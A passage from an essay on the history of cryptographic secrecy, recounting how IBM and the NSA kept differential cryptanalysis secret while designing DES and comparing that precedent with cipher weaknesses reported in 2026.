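In the second case, differential cryptanalysis, secrecy lasted much longer and protected more. This attack targets ciphers that scramble data in blocks. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and studies the differences between the encrypted versions. In a good cipher, every such difference is about equally rare. If one appears with unusually high probability p, the attacker can use it to work out parts of the key, typically from a small multiple of 1/p pairs.

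IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA already knew of it, according to Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and presented it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design principles secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and reduced America's advantage in cryptography.

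DES protected its users against the attack for years before they knew it existed. Biham and Shamir's improved version needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break full DES, which made it impractical. Secrecy also preserved the NSA's ability to use the technique against weaker foreign ciphers, although the public record does not show how often it did.

Secrecy kept this knowledge from everyone else. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir later broke with their method. FEAL's designers might have avoided the weakness if IBM had explained the design of DES. Secrecy also added to critics' fear that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES's central tables, and IBM could not reassure them without revealing the attack.

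The critics were wrong about the tables, which secret expertise had strengthened, but they were right to worry about the key. The NSA had persuaded IBM that 56 bits was long enough, while academics had warned that a powerful computer could try every possible key. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. Another outsider, Mitsuru Matsui, had published linear cryptanalysis in 1993, an attack that IBM had apparently not planned for.

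DES is the better precedent for the 2026 findings because it also involved an attack, and the people who knew the secret could guide the public to a safer design. Organisations that adopt post-quantum standards can likewise gain protection without learning what is wrong with the old methods. But the IBM team designed its defence before DES came into use, whereas the weaknesses found in 2026 are in systems people already depend on.

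A secret is also unlikely to last 16 years now. Few people outside governments studied cryptography in the 1970s, but in 2026 two companies made discoveries within months and a third reported rapid progress. The historical record may understate how long secrecy can last, because outsiders cannot count the discoveries that agencies still keep secret. But those agencies had no competitors who could set thousands of AI agents to work on the same mathematics.
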